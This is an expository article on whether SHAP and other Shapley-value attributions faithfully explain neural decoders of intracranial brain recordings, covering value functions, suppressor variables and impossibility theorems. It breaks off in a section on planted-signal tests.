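# Testing Shapley explanations of neural decoders against known manipulations of the brain

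## Decoders, Shapley values and brain manipulations

A neural decoder is a model that predicts a stimulus, an action, a symptom or a brain state from recorded brain activity. Engineers build decoders to control cursors and robotic limbs, and doctors hope to use them to adjust implanted brain stimulators as a patient's condition changes. Neuroscientists also use them to learn which parts of the brain carry which information. To do this, they need to know which recorded signals a prediction came from, but the most accurate decoders are usually too complicated for anyone to work that out by inspecting their weights.

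An attribution method gives each input of a model a score meant to measure how much that input contributed to the output. Many such methods compute Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the parties that produced it. SHAP is the family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for the inputs of a trained model. Explanations of any kind are still rare in clinical work. Schopp, D’Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, cite a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used an explanation. SHAP was the method those studies named most often.

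An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong, and for most decoders there is no known correct attribution to compare it with. Unlike people who explain credit scores or photo classifiers, neuroscientists can drug, stimulate, silence or remove the tissue they record from, and so learn about it independently of the decoder.

### What the electrodes record

Most recordings from inside the human skull come from people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and many patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main kinds of implant. Electrocorticography uses grids or strips of contacts on the surface of the cortex. Stereo-electroencephalography uses thin shafts that enter the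 brain, with contacts along their length, so it can reach deep structures.

A typical grid has 8 rows of 8 contacts set 10 mm apart, as in the *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception*. Surgeons usually implant 5 to 15 depth electrode shafts with 8 to 18 contacts each, according to *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They choose the locations based on the suspected source of the seizures. No two patients have the same coverage, and some regions are not recorded in any patient.

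Each contact measures a voltage, the local field potential (LFP). It arises mainly from the currents that flow when neurons receive input from other neurons, summed over the tissue around the electrode. (Some researchers reserve the term for fine electrodes inside the tissue, but Stockart and colleagues also use it for surface grids and depth electrodes.) A standard clinical contact picks up signals from roughly 3 to 5 mm of cortex, without a sharp boundary. In *The Listening Zone of Human Electrocorticographic Field Potential Recordings*, McCarty, Woolnough and colleagues (2022) stress that every contact mixes several sources, and that slow signals stay similar over longer distances than fast ones. Neighbouring contacts therefore record some of the same activity. Subtracting one contact's voltage from the next can reduce this overlap but seldom removes it. The remaining overlap makes it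 hard to tell which contact a decoder used.

Decoders rarely take the raw voltage as input. Researchers first split it by frequency and measure the power, meaning the strength of the fluctuations, in each of several bands. Carver, Saltoun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards automated sleep-stage classification for adaptive deep brain stimulation targeting sleep*, used eight:

| Band | Range (Hz) |
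|---|---|
| Delta | 0–3 |
| Theta | 3–7 |
| Alpha | 7–13 |
| Low beta | 13–20 |
| High beta | 20–30 |
| Low gamma | 30–90 |
| High gamma | 90–200 |
| High-frequency oscillations | 200–350 |

The boundaries between frequency bands are conventions that vary between laboratories. *Comparison of tuning properties of gamma and high-gamma power*, for instance, puts gamma at 30 to 70 Hz and high gamma above 80 Hz. Researchers are especially interested in high gamma because its power rises and falls with the firing of neurons close to the electrode. One input to a decoder might be "high-beta power at contact 12 during the last 30 seconds". A patient with 100 contacts, each measured in eight bands, provides 800 such inputs.

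### Training and testing a decoder

*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) treats decoding as an ordinary regression or classification problem. The data form a table in which each row is a trial or a short stretch of time. Each column is an input except the last, which holds the value to predict, such as which button the patient pressed. Training adjusts the decoder's parameters until its predictions fit the last column. The decoder can be a linear regression with one weight per input or a neural network with millions of weights.

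A flexible decoder can fit the noise in its training rows and then fail on new ones, so researchers score it on held-out rows that were not used in training. Carver and colleagues trained on 75% of their 30-second stretches of sleep and tested on the other 25%. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher cuts the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The score means little if information from the test rows leaks into training. Glaser and colleagues point out that trying many decoders and reporting whichever did best on the test rows is also a leak, even if none of them was trained on those rows.

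Researchers compare held-out accuracy with chance. If a patient presses the left and right buttons equally often, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a decoder with 70% accuracy is 20 percentage points above chance.

### The Shapley value

Suppose a decoder predicts the button press from two brain regions, A and B. It performs at chance with neither region, 20 points above chance with A alone, 10 with B alone, and 40 with both. How much of the 40 is due to A?

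The two obvious ways of dividing the 40 points between the regions give the wrong total. Crediting each region with what the decoder achieves using that region alone gives 20 to A and 10 to B, which leaves 10 points unassigned. Crediting each region with what the decoder loses without it gives 30 to A (40 − 10) and 20 to B (40 − 20), which is 10 points too many.

A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the regions join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. A adds 20 when it joins first and 30 when it joins after B, so A receives 25. B adds 10 when it joins first and 20 when it joins after A, so B receives 15. The two shares sum to 40.

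For any number of players, write $N$ for the full set, $n$ for their number, and $v(S)$ for the total that a subset $S$ achieves, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. The share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the value $i$ adds when it joins the players in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those players arrive before $i$ when the order is random. With three regions, the probability is one-third that a given region arrives first, one-third that it arrives last, and one-sixth for each of the two cases in which it arrives second, after one of the other regions.

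The mathematician Lloyd Shapley justified the rule in 1953 by showing that it follows from a few requirements. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives three axioms; Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the now common list of four, which separates out a condition that Sobolev's version folds into efficiency:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total that all players achieve together.
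- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset of the others receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two other totals, say correct answers in the morning and correct answers in the afternoon, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms, because any total can be broken into parts that the axioms divide in only one way. In the example, A earns 20 on its own, B earns 10, and the pair earns a further 10 that neither could earn without the other. The null-player and efficiency axioms assign the 20 wholly to A and the first 10 wholly to B. Symmetry splits the pair's 10 equally, and additivity combines the parts to give A 25 and B 15. The same reasoning applies to any total and any number of players.

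The axioms do not specify the value function $v$, the rule that fixes the model's output when only some inputs count as known. To evaluate the decoder with A alone, one researcher might train a new decoder on A's signals, while another might keep the original decoder and replace B's signals with typical values. The two procedures can give different totals, and hence different shares, but both sets of shares will satisfy every axiom.

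SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a single prediction among the inputs, so that their values sum to the difference between the model's output in that case and its average output. It needs no retraining, because it averages the trained model's output over values that the absent inputs might have taken. The paper also provides ways to approximate the result quickly.

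The 20/10/40 example divides accuracy over many trials instead. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) developed SAGE, a Shapley method for such totals. By contrast, a region can have a large SHAP value on a trial where the decoder was wrong, and may have pushed the decoder towards the wrong button. Neuroscientists who want one ranking from SHAP usually pool over cases. Carver and colleagues, for example, computed a value for every band in every test stretch of sleep and took the median of the absolute values.

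Shapley values often have to be approximated because the number of subsets doubles with every input. Eight bands make 256 subsets, which a laptop can handle. Twenty inputs make more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty inputs. It is far from feasible for a patient with 800 inputs, so researchers sample some of the orders, exploit the structure of a particular type of model, or group the inputs by region before they start.

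### Four ways to manipulate a brain

A drug such as an anaesthetic, or levodopa for Parkinson's disease, reaches the whole brain through the blood and acts wherever its chemical targets are. If behaviour or the recorded signal changes after the dose, researchers conclude that the chemical system affects it, but they can seldom conclude much about any one brain area. Because the experimenter knows who received the drug, each session can be labelled reliably, and researchers can train a decoder to tell drug from placebo.

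Electrical stimulation passes current through an electrode contact, often one that also records. When the current makes a finger twitch or a patient see a flash, researchers take this to show that activity at the site is sufficient to produce the effect. It does not show that the finger normally needs that site to move. Current also excites nerve fibres that pass by the electrode, so the effect may begin somewhere else.

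Inactivation temporarily silences brain tissue. Researchers can inject muscimol, a drug that activates inhibitory receptors and quiets the neurons around the needle for hours. They can also cool a patch of cortex or, in animals with genetically altered neurons, use light to stop the firing within a fraction of a second. If performance falls while the tissue is silent and recovers when its activity returns, researchers usually conclude that the behaviour depends on that tissue.

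A lasting lesion supports the same kind of conclusion, but the experimenter has less control. Damage from strokes and injuries doesn't follow the boundaries of regions, and surgeons choose which tissue to remove for medical reasons. The rest of the brain also has time to adapt, so a region whose loss was crippling in the first week may look dispensable after a year. With enough different lesions, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) can compute Shapley values for the tissue itself, using behaviour as the total to divide.

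### Reliance, information and necessity

Saying that a brain region "matters" can mean three different things. Reliance means that the decoder's output would change if someone changed the input from that region and ran the decoder again. Information means that the signal recorded there is statistically associated with what is being decoded, whether or not any decoder or brain uses the association. Necessity means that the animal's or person's behaviour suffers when the region is disabled.

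Suppose a commuter guesses each morning whether the train will be late from how crowded the platform is, and never looks at the departure board, which gives the delay to the minute. The guess relies on the crowd and not on the board, even though the board carries more information. Neither is necessary for the train, which would arrive at the same time if the platform were cleared or the board switched off. The driver is necessary, but because a driver turns up every day, the driver's presence carries no information about which days the train will be late.

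In a fourth case, a shrewder commuter checks the football fixture list and discounts the crowd on match days, when supporters fill the platform whether or not the train is delayed. The fixture list has no association with delays, but relying on it improves the commuter's guess. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats credit given to suppressors as a serious obstacle to interpreting attributions.

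The same mismatches occur in the brain. Glaser and colleagues note that a powerful decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, which holds information about everything in view, even though classifying images is not thought to be the retina's main job. They also warn that activity that precedes a movement does not necessarily cause it. Somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and the sense of the body's position, may receive a copy of a motor command before the arm moves. A decoder could then predict the movement from a region that does not help produce it. Conversely, some brainstem structures keep an animal awake, so disabling them stops all button pressing, but their activity need not differ between a left press and a right one.

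A brain region can be necessary for a behaviour even though nothing of substance originates there. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a late train A that delays train B, which in turn delays train C. If B had somehow arrived on time, C would have too, yet B may have added no delay beyond what it inherited from A. Likewise, silencing a region that only relays signals makes the behaviour fail.

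Depending on the value function, a Shapley value can be closer to measuring the model's reliance or the information in the data, the choice named in the title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Neither version measures necessity, because a trained decoder and recordings don't show what the animal would have done without the tissue.

### What a ground truth would have to be

A ground truth is a correct answer known independently of the method under test. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. It can refer to the features that actually determine the label, or to the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has found the right relationship. An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the model relies on, so faithfulness can only be tested against the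 model's own behaviour.

Suppose region A produces the button press and region B only receives a copy of the command, but B's electrodes are less noisy and the trained decoder uses B alone. A faithful attribution then gives B all the credit. An expert on motor control would find that implausible and might mark it as an error, because A produces the movement, even though the attribution describes the decoder correctly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which deals with image classifiers, calls ground truth for real-world data fundamentally ill-defined because a correct explanation depends on the particular trained network, which may have learned shortcuts that no person would expect.

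The reference answer for testing Shapley scores must describe the decoder being explained, and it can't come from another attribution method. It must also be as fine-grained as the scores. Knowing that the hippocampus matters doesn't tell us whether theta power at contact 12 deserves more credit than high gamma at contact 13. Some inputs must have a known score of zero, or a method that spreads credit over every input will pass. The answer must be in the same units as the scores, since a share of accuracy and a share of one prediction are different quantities. If we get the answer by changing an input, we must keep that input within the range the decoder was trained on. Outside that range, the output may shift simply because the training data included no such values.

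Manipulating a brain seems to provide much of this. The experimenter chooses where and when to intervene, and so knows both without relying on a model. Real and sham manipulations can alternate at random, so that fatigue and practice affect both alike. The same electrodes can record before, during and after the manipulation, and their signals contain the real overlap and noise that a simulation can only imitate. A fairly obvious test is to train a decoder on the intact brain, compute SHAP values, silence the region with the highest score and observe the effect.

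If the animal can no longer do the task after the manipulation, the region was necessary for the task. A change in the decoder's output on the new recordings shows that the decoder relied on something the manipulation altered. That change gives a score for region A only if we know that the manipulation changed A's recorded signals and left the decoder's other inputs alone.

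## What the mathematics says a Shapley value can show

Imagine two neighbouring electrodes. Electrode 1 picks up the thing we want to decode, $s$, which might be how hard a patient is about to squeeze a handle, mixed with background activity $d$ that has nothing to do with squeezing. Electrode 2 picks up only the background. Let $s$ and $d$ be independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the electrodes record

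$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The decoder $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2$ equals $s$ on every trial, so its error is zero. Electrode 2 is a suppressor variable. It is useless for predicting $s$ on its own, but it lets the decoder cancel the noise in electrode 1. Without electrode 2, the best linear decoder is $x_1/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5.

Stefan Haufe and colleagues used a version of this example in 2014 to show that the weights of a linear model can mislead. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how a range of attribution methods would behave in a nearly identical case, where the target has only two values. The result for Shapley values depends on the value function.

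### Three ways to leave an input out

A trained decoder needs a number for every input each time it runs. To get its output "without" electrode 2, we have to put something in electrode 2's place, and the value function is the rule for choosing it. Write $x_S$ for the recorded values of the inputs we keep and $\bar S$ for the inputs we leave out. Three rules are common:

- Fixed baseline: $v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$. The missing inputs take their values from one reference recording $b$, often all zeros or the average of each channel.
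- Independent replacement, usually called "interventional": $v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]$. The missing inputs take values from randomly chosen trials, whatever the kept inputs are doing, and we average the outputs.
- Conditional expectation: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. We average only over trials in which the kept inputs had the values we observed.

In each case we subtract $v(\emptyset)$, the output with nothing known, so that the total starts from zero. In the example, $v(\emptyset)$ is already zero if the baseline is zero.

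A reader can't tell from the label SHAP which rule a researcher used. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, computes the interventional version. There are also rules beyond these three. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight variants in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, including one that draws each missing input separately and one that samples uniformly from a range and ignores the data's distribution.

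In the interventional calculation, if we know only $x_1$, the replacement for $x_2$ averages to 0, so $v(\{1\})=x_1$. If we know only $x_2$, then $v(\{2\})=-x_2$. Each electrode adds the same amount whether it joins first or second, so the Shapley values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. They follow the general rule that *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives for linear models, in which an input's interventional value is its weight multiplied by its difference from its average.

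In a trial with $s=1$ and $d=-1$, electrode 1 reads 0, electrode 2 reads −1, and the decoder correctly outputs 1. The interventional values are 0 for electrode 1 and 1 for electrode 2, so electrode 2 gets all the credit even though it carries no information about the squeeze.

That trial is an extreme case, but electrode 2 also gets a large share of the credit on average. The mean absolute Shapley value is about 1.13 for electrode 1 and 0.80 for electrode 2, which gives electrode 2 about 41% of the total. Keeping only the top-ranked electrode would not reliably solve the problem. If two electrodes both recorded $s+d$ and the decoder averaged them before subtracting $d$, each would have a mean absolute value of 0.56, and the suppressor would rank first with 0.80.

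For the conditional values we need to know what one electrode reveals about the decoder's output. Signal and noise have equal variance, so on average half of whatever electrode 1 reads is signal, and $v(\{1\})=x_1/2$. Electrode 2 reveals nothing about $s$, so $v(\{2\})=0$. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{x_1}{2}+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)=\tfrac34x_1-\tfrac12x_2,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\left(x_1-x_2-\tfrac{x_1}{2}\right)=\tfrac14x_1-\tfrac12x_2.$$

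| Rule | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Values when $s=1$, $d=-1$ | Electrode 2's share of mean absolute credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | $x_1$ | $-x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 41% |
| Interventional | $x_1$ | $-x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 41% |
| Conditional | $\tfrac34x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ | $\tfrac14x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 31% |

The conditional rule doesn't fix the suppressor problem, even though it accounts for the correlations in the data. Electrode 2 still gets credit because it is informative once we know what electrode 1 reads. Wilming and colleagues find the same in their version, and note that the suppressor's conditional value also depends on the reading of the other input.

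Different fixed baselines can produce very different divisions. Suppose the baseline is a trial with $s=0$ and the same noise, $d=-1$, so that both electrodes read −1. Electrode 1 then gets 1 and electrode 2 gets 0, the reverse of the result with a baseline of zeros. Both calculations are correct. The baseline of zeros compares the trial with a silent recording, while the other compares it with a trial that had the same background activity but no squeeze.

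### Recordings that no brain produces

Fixed baselines and independent replacement both run the decoder on mixtures of real and substituted values. When electrodes are correlated, many of these mixtures are recordings that no brain would produce.

If two adjacent contacts have signals with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.32 in real recordings. Replacing one contact's value with a value from a random trial raises this to 1.41, about 4.5 times as large. A baseline of zeros can be worse. When one contact reads 3 and we set its neighbour to 0, the neighbour is about nine standard deviations from the value expected given the first contact's reading.

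The problem is worse when some inputs are calculated from others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the other two. Replacing the third input almost always gives a value that is not the product of the other two. A decoder that takes in both total power and the power in each band has the same problem, because a replaced total no longer matches the power in the bands.

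For the decoder $x_1-x_2$ this hardly matters, because a linear decoder applies the same weights everywhere. But training constrains a flexible network's outputs only where there are data. Elsewhere the outputs can be more or less arbitrary, and they still enter the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

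The conditional rule avoids impossible recordings, but it requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones, for every possible subset of known inputs. For a patient with 800 inputs that means $2^{800}$ distributions, so researchers have to model them, and the explanation then depends on that model as well as on the decoder.

Conditional Shapley values also depend on which inputs we include. Suppose we add a third electrode that records an exact copy of electrode 2, and leave the decoder as $x_1-x_2$. On the trial with $s=1$ and $d=-1$, the conditional values change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.67 for electrode 1 and 0.17 for each of the others. Electrode 1's credit rises by a third although the decoder has not changed. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for duplicated inputs in general. The interventional values stay at 0 for electrode 1 and 1 for electrode 2, and the copy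 gets 0.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows something similar with health survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When the researchers included body mass index in the explanation, it received conditional credit, although it was not an input to the model. That could help someone check whether a model indirectly uses an attribute its designers left out, but it would make it harder to tell which contacts a decoder relied on.

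According to Sarpong and Commey, the interventional and conditional rules agree only when the inputs are independent. Neighbouring electrodes almost never are.

### Dividing accuracy instead of output

Since the trouble comes from crediting outputs, a natural alternative is to credit accuracy, as SAGE does. The total to be divided is then the reduction in mean squared error compared with always guessing 0, which has an error of 1. The decoder stays the same, and averages replace any missing inputs. Electrode 1 alone gives the output $s+d$, with an error of 1, which is no reduction. Electrode 2 alone gives $-d$, with an error of 2, which is an increase of 1. Together they reduce the error by 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for electrode 1 and 0 for electrode 2.

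That zero looks like the answer we wanted. It arises because, for any linear decoder that minimises squared error, each input's share is its weight multiplied by its covariance with the target, so an input with no covariance gets zero. Wilming and colleagues similarly get zero for their suppressor by dividing up the explained variance.

Electrode 2 gets a Shapley value of zero because it raises the error by 1 when it joins first and lowers it by 1 when it joins second. The decoder still needs electrode 2. If we train a new decoder for each subset instead, electrode 1 alone reduces the error by 0.5, and the Shapley values become 0.75 for electrode 1 and 0.25 for electrode 2, the suppressor.

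### Haufe's activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues proposed turning the problem round. A decoder's weights describe how to extract the signal from the recordings. The activation pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each recording. Formally, we write the recordings as

$$x=a\,f(x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over and has no correlation with the output. The pattern $a$ is then each channel's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. For a linear decoder with weights $w$, those covariances are $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$. In the example, $x_1$ has variance 2, $x_2$ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so

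$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $s$, which has variance 1, so the division changes nothing and the pattern is $(1,0)$. This matches how we built the recordings, where $s$ reaches electrode 1 at full strength and doesn't reach electrode 2.

The pattern reflects information about the target only if the output is a good proxy for it. Suppose the engineer had used the decoder $x_1/2$, which ignores electrode 2. Its output still contains the noise that electrode 2 records. The covariances with the output are now 1 for electrode 1 and 0.5 for electrode 2, so electrode 2 gets half as much as electrode 1 despite having no information about the target and no influence on the decoder. Using each channel's covariance with the true target would give electrode 2 a zero again, but the result would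 no longer depend on the decoder.

### Silencing a channel and removing a source

Suppose someone switches off channel 2, so the decoder receives 0 from it. The output becomes $s+d$ and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that a drug abolishes $d$ in the tissue that generates it. The decoder again receives 0 from channel 2, but electrode 1 has also lost the noise and reads $s$. The output is still $s$, and the error stays at 0.

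| Manipulation | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $s+d$ | $d$ | $s$ | 0 |
| Switch off channel 2 | $s+d$ | 0 | $s+d$ | 1 |
| Remove $d$ at its source | $s$ | 0 | $s$ | 0 |
| Stop $d$ from reaching electrode 1 | $s$ | $d$ | $s-d$ | 1 |

Electrode 2 gives a flat recording whether its channel is dead or the source is silenced, so an experimenter who looked only at that electrode could not tell which had happened. Yet its interventional credit of 41% looks justified if the channel is dead and absurd if the source is silenced. Stopping $d$ from reaching electrode 1 makes that electrode's signal perfectly clean but makes the decoder worse, because the decoder still subtracts the noise recorded at electrode 2, which electrode 1 no longer contains.

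Independent replacement models tampering with a channel. Injecting muscimol near electrode 2 is closer to removing a source, because the drug silences tissue whose activity reaches more than one contact. So if a researcher silences the tissue under a contact with a high SHAP value and the decoder works as well as before, that doesn't refute the SHAP value. To use the result as a test, the researcher would need to know how the silenced activity had reached every channel.

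Janzing and colleagues provide a method for crediting sources. They write a quantity as a function of the independent noise terms that feed into it, and use Shapley values to divide its uncertainty among those terms. In the example, the method attributes all of the output's variance to $s$ and none to $d$, which agrees with the imagined drug experiment. But it requires a causal model of how the sources combine, which would be hard to obtain for 100 contacts in a human brain.

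### Should a suppressor get credit?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding, Haufe and colleagues (2023) argue that a method should count an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Much of their argument concerns how people interpret explanations. When a method highlights a brain region for predicting a disease, people usually take the region to be a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. In the paper's example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a physiological marker used to diagnose it differs between them. A good model uses sex to correct the marker, and a clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

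Some evidence suggests that readers get less from these scores than they think. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight Shapley variants made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but explanations made the reviewers more confident. The experiment did not specifically test suppressors.

Both sides of this dispute accept that the decoder uses electrode 2. Wilming and colleagues distinguish inputs that influence a model from inputs associated with its target, and they count a suppressor as influential. Researchers on the other side hold that an explanation of a decoder should credit every input that changes its output, and no others.

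*True to the Model or True to the Data?* takes that view for most uses of explainable AI, and tests it on loan defaults. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them, in order, to their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when features were ranked by interventional values than by conditional values. The test is close to circular, since in a linear model the interventional value is the effect of moving a feature to its average. Still, the conditional values did badly because they credited features that had no effect on the output, which is a real failing in an explanation of a model.

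The same paper makes an exception for scientific discovery. The researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they shared credit with genes the lasso had dropped. This advantage may not carry over to a neuroscientist's search for informative contacts, because the researchers did not design the simulation around suppressors, which conditional values also credit in the two-electrode example.

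Requiring an association specifies which inputs should get zero, but not how much credit the others deserve. Wilming and colleagues concede that if a suppressor carries even a little of the signal, its correct score is unclear. They also leave interactions between inputs to future work, and the requirement can give badly wrong results when inputs interact. Suppose a patient presses the left button whenever two contacts have voltages of the same sign and the right button whenever the signs differ. If each voltage is positive half the time, independently of the other, neither contact alone has any association with the button. Under the requirement, both contacts would get zero, even though their voltages together determine the button completely.

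In a test of faithfulness, the credit given to electrode 2 is therefore correct. A benchmark that marks it as an error is testing for information about the squeeze instead. SHAP values alone can't show where the brain represents the squeeze, so anyone who wants to know that also needs to check each channel's association with the target.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several papers have proved that Shapley values cannot do what people want from them. The proofs are correct, but their implications depend heavily on what each paper assumes people want.

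*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a set of input values that guarantees the output, but would not if any value were dropped. The paper shows that for some functions, irrelevant inputs get credit while relevant ones get exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions (those with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs) of any number of variables.

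In a simple example, a seizure alarm sounds if either of two contacts shows a spike, and each contact spikes half the time, independently of the other. On one trial, contact 1 spikes and contact 2 doesn't. The spike at contact 1 guarantees the alarm, so contact 2 is irrelevant, yet its interventional Shapley value is −1/8, compared with 3/8 for contact 1. The small negative value seems defensible, because a quiet contact 2 makes the alarm less likely when the state of contact 1 is unknown. The theorems establish that Shapley values don't track this particular notion of relevance. They are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often real decoders behave like the constructed functions.

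Kumar and colleagues raise a related complaint about models that multiply their inputs. If the inputs are independent and average to zero, every input gets an equal share of the product, even when one is far larger than the others. This would apply to a decoder that multiplied voltages from different contacts. But equal shares seem to describe such a model's reliance on its inputs correctly, because setting any one of them to zero makes the whole product zero.

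*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with correlated inputs, so it is closer to the case of neighbouring electrodes. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can differ in which input matters more. In the earlier example, where electrode 3 is a copy of electrode 2, the decoders $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1-x_3$ are both perfect, but each uses an electrode that the other doesn't. A ranking that is faithful to both decoders has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable, and a ranking that ties electrodes 2 and 3 isn't complete.

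This theorem does not prevent us from explaining a particular trained decoder, but it seriously undermines the common inference from "the decoder relied on contact 12" to "contact 12 matters in this patient", because retraining might have produced a decoder that relied on contact 13.

The result with the widest reach comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Take two ways in which a decoder's output might behave as one input moves within some range of its present value, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the attribution for one prediction and has to say which behaviour the decoder has. The theorem states that the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. It makes four assumptions:

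- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the background data.
- The method is linear, so in a decoder that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The input varies continuously, and the background data include some values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible decoders is rich enough to contain the behaviours in question, joined to straight-line pieces outside the range. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

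The proof relies on the average over the background. We can leave a decoder unchanged near the present input and change it elsewhere to give the score any value we like. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of how a score can mislead about local behaviour. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x=1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. The function peaks at $x=1$, so raising $x$ would lower the output, although a person might conclude the opposite from the positive score.

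This theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradient, the slope of the output with respect to an input, is not complete, and it answers the question correctly for small enough changes. The theorem also does not apply to linear decoders such as $x_1-x_2$. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP values but have not proved one. They consider the scores for one prediction at a time, whereas neuroscientists often pool scores over thousands of predictions.

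The range can be wide enough to include zero, so the theorem also applies to whether switching off a channel would change the output, as long as some of the background data lie outside the range. It does not apply to this question when the baseline is all zeros. If a decoder adds up separate effects of its inputs, an input's Shapley value against that baseline is exactly the drop in output from setting the input to zero. This is a good reason to match the value function to the manipulation being studied.

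Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst case need not be typical. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. Interventional SHAP values predicted these results about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked on the images. SHAP compares an input with the whole background and was never a measure of small local changes, but people do use it as one.

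Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model. They prove that this works if the output can change only so steeply. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that we vary together.

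## Tests with planted signals

In the two-electrode example, we knew what each electrode carried because we had built the recordings. A planted-signal test uses the same idea on a larger scale. The researcher generates data in which only certain inputs carry information about the label, trains a decoder, computes an attribution for every input, and checks how much of the attribution goes to the informative inputs.

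### Signals planted in small images

Wilming and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Scrutinizing XAI*, the paper that argued for requiring an association with the target. Their images have 8 × 8 pixels, so a classifier gets 64 inputs. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,d\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta.$$

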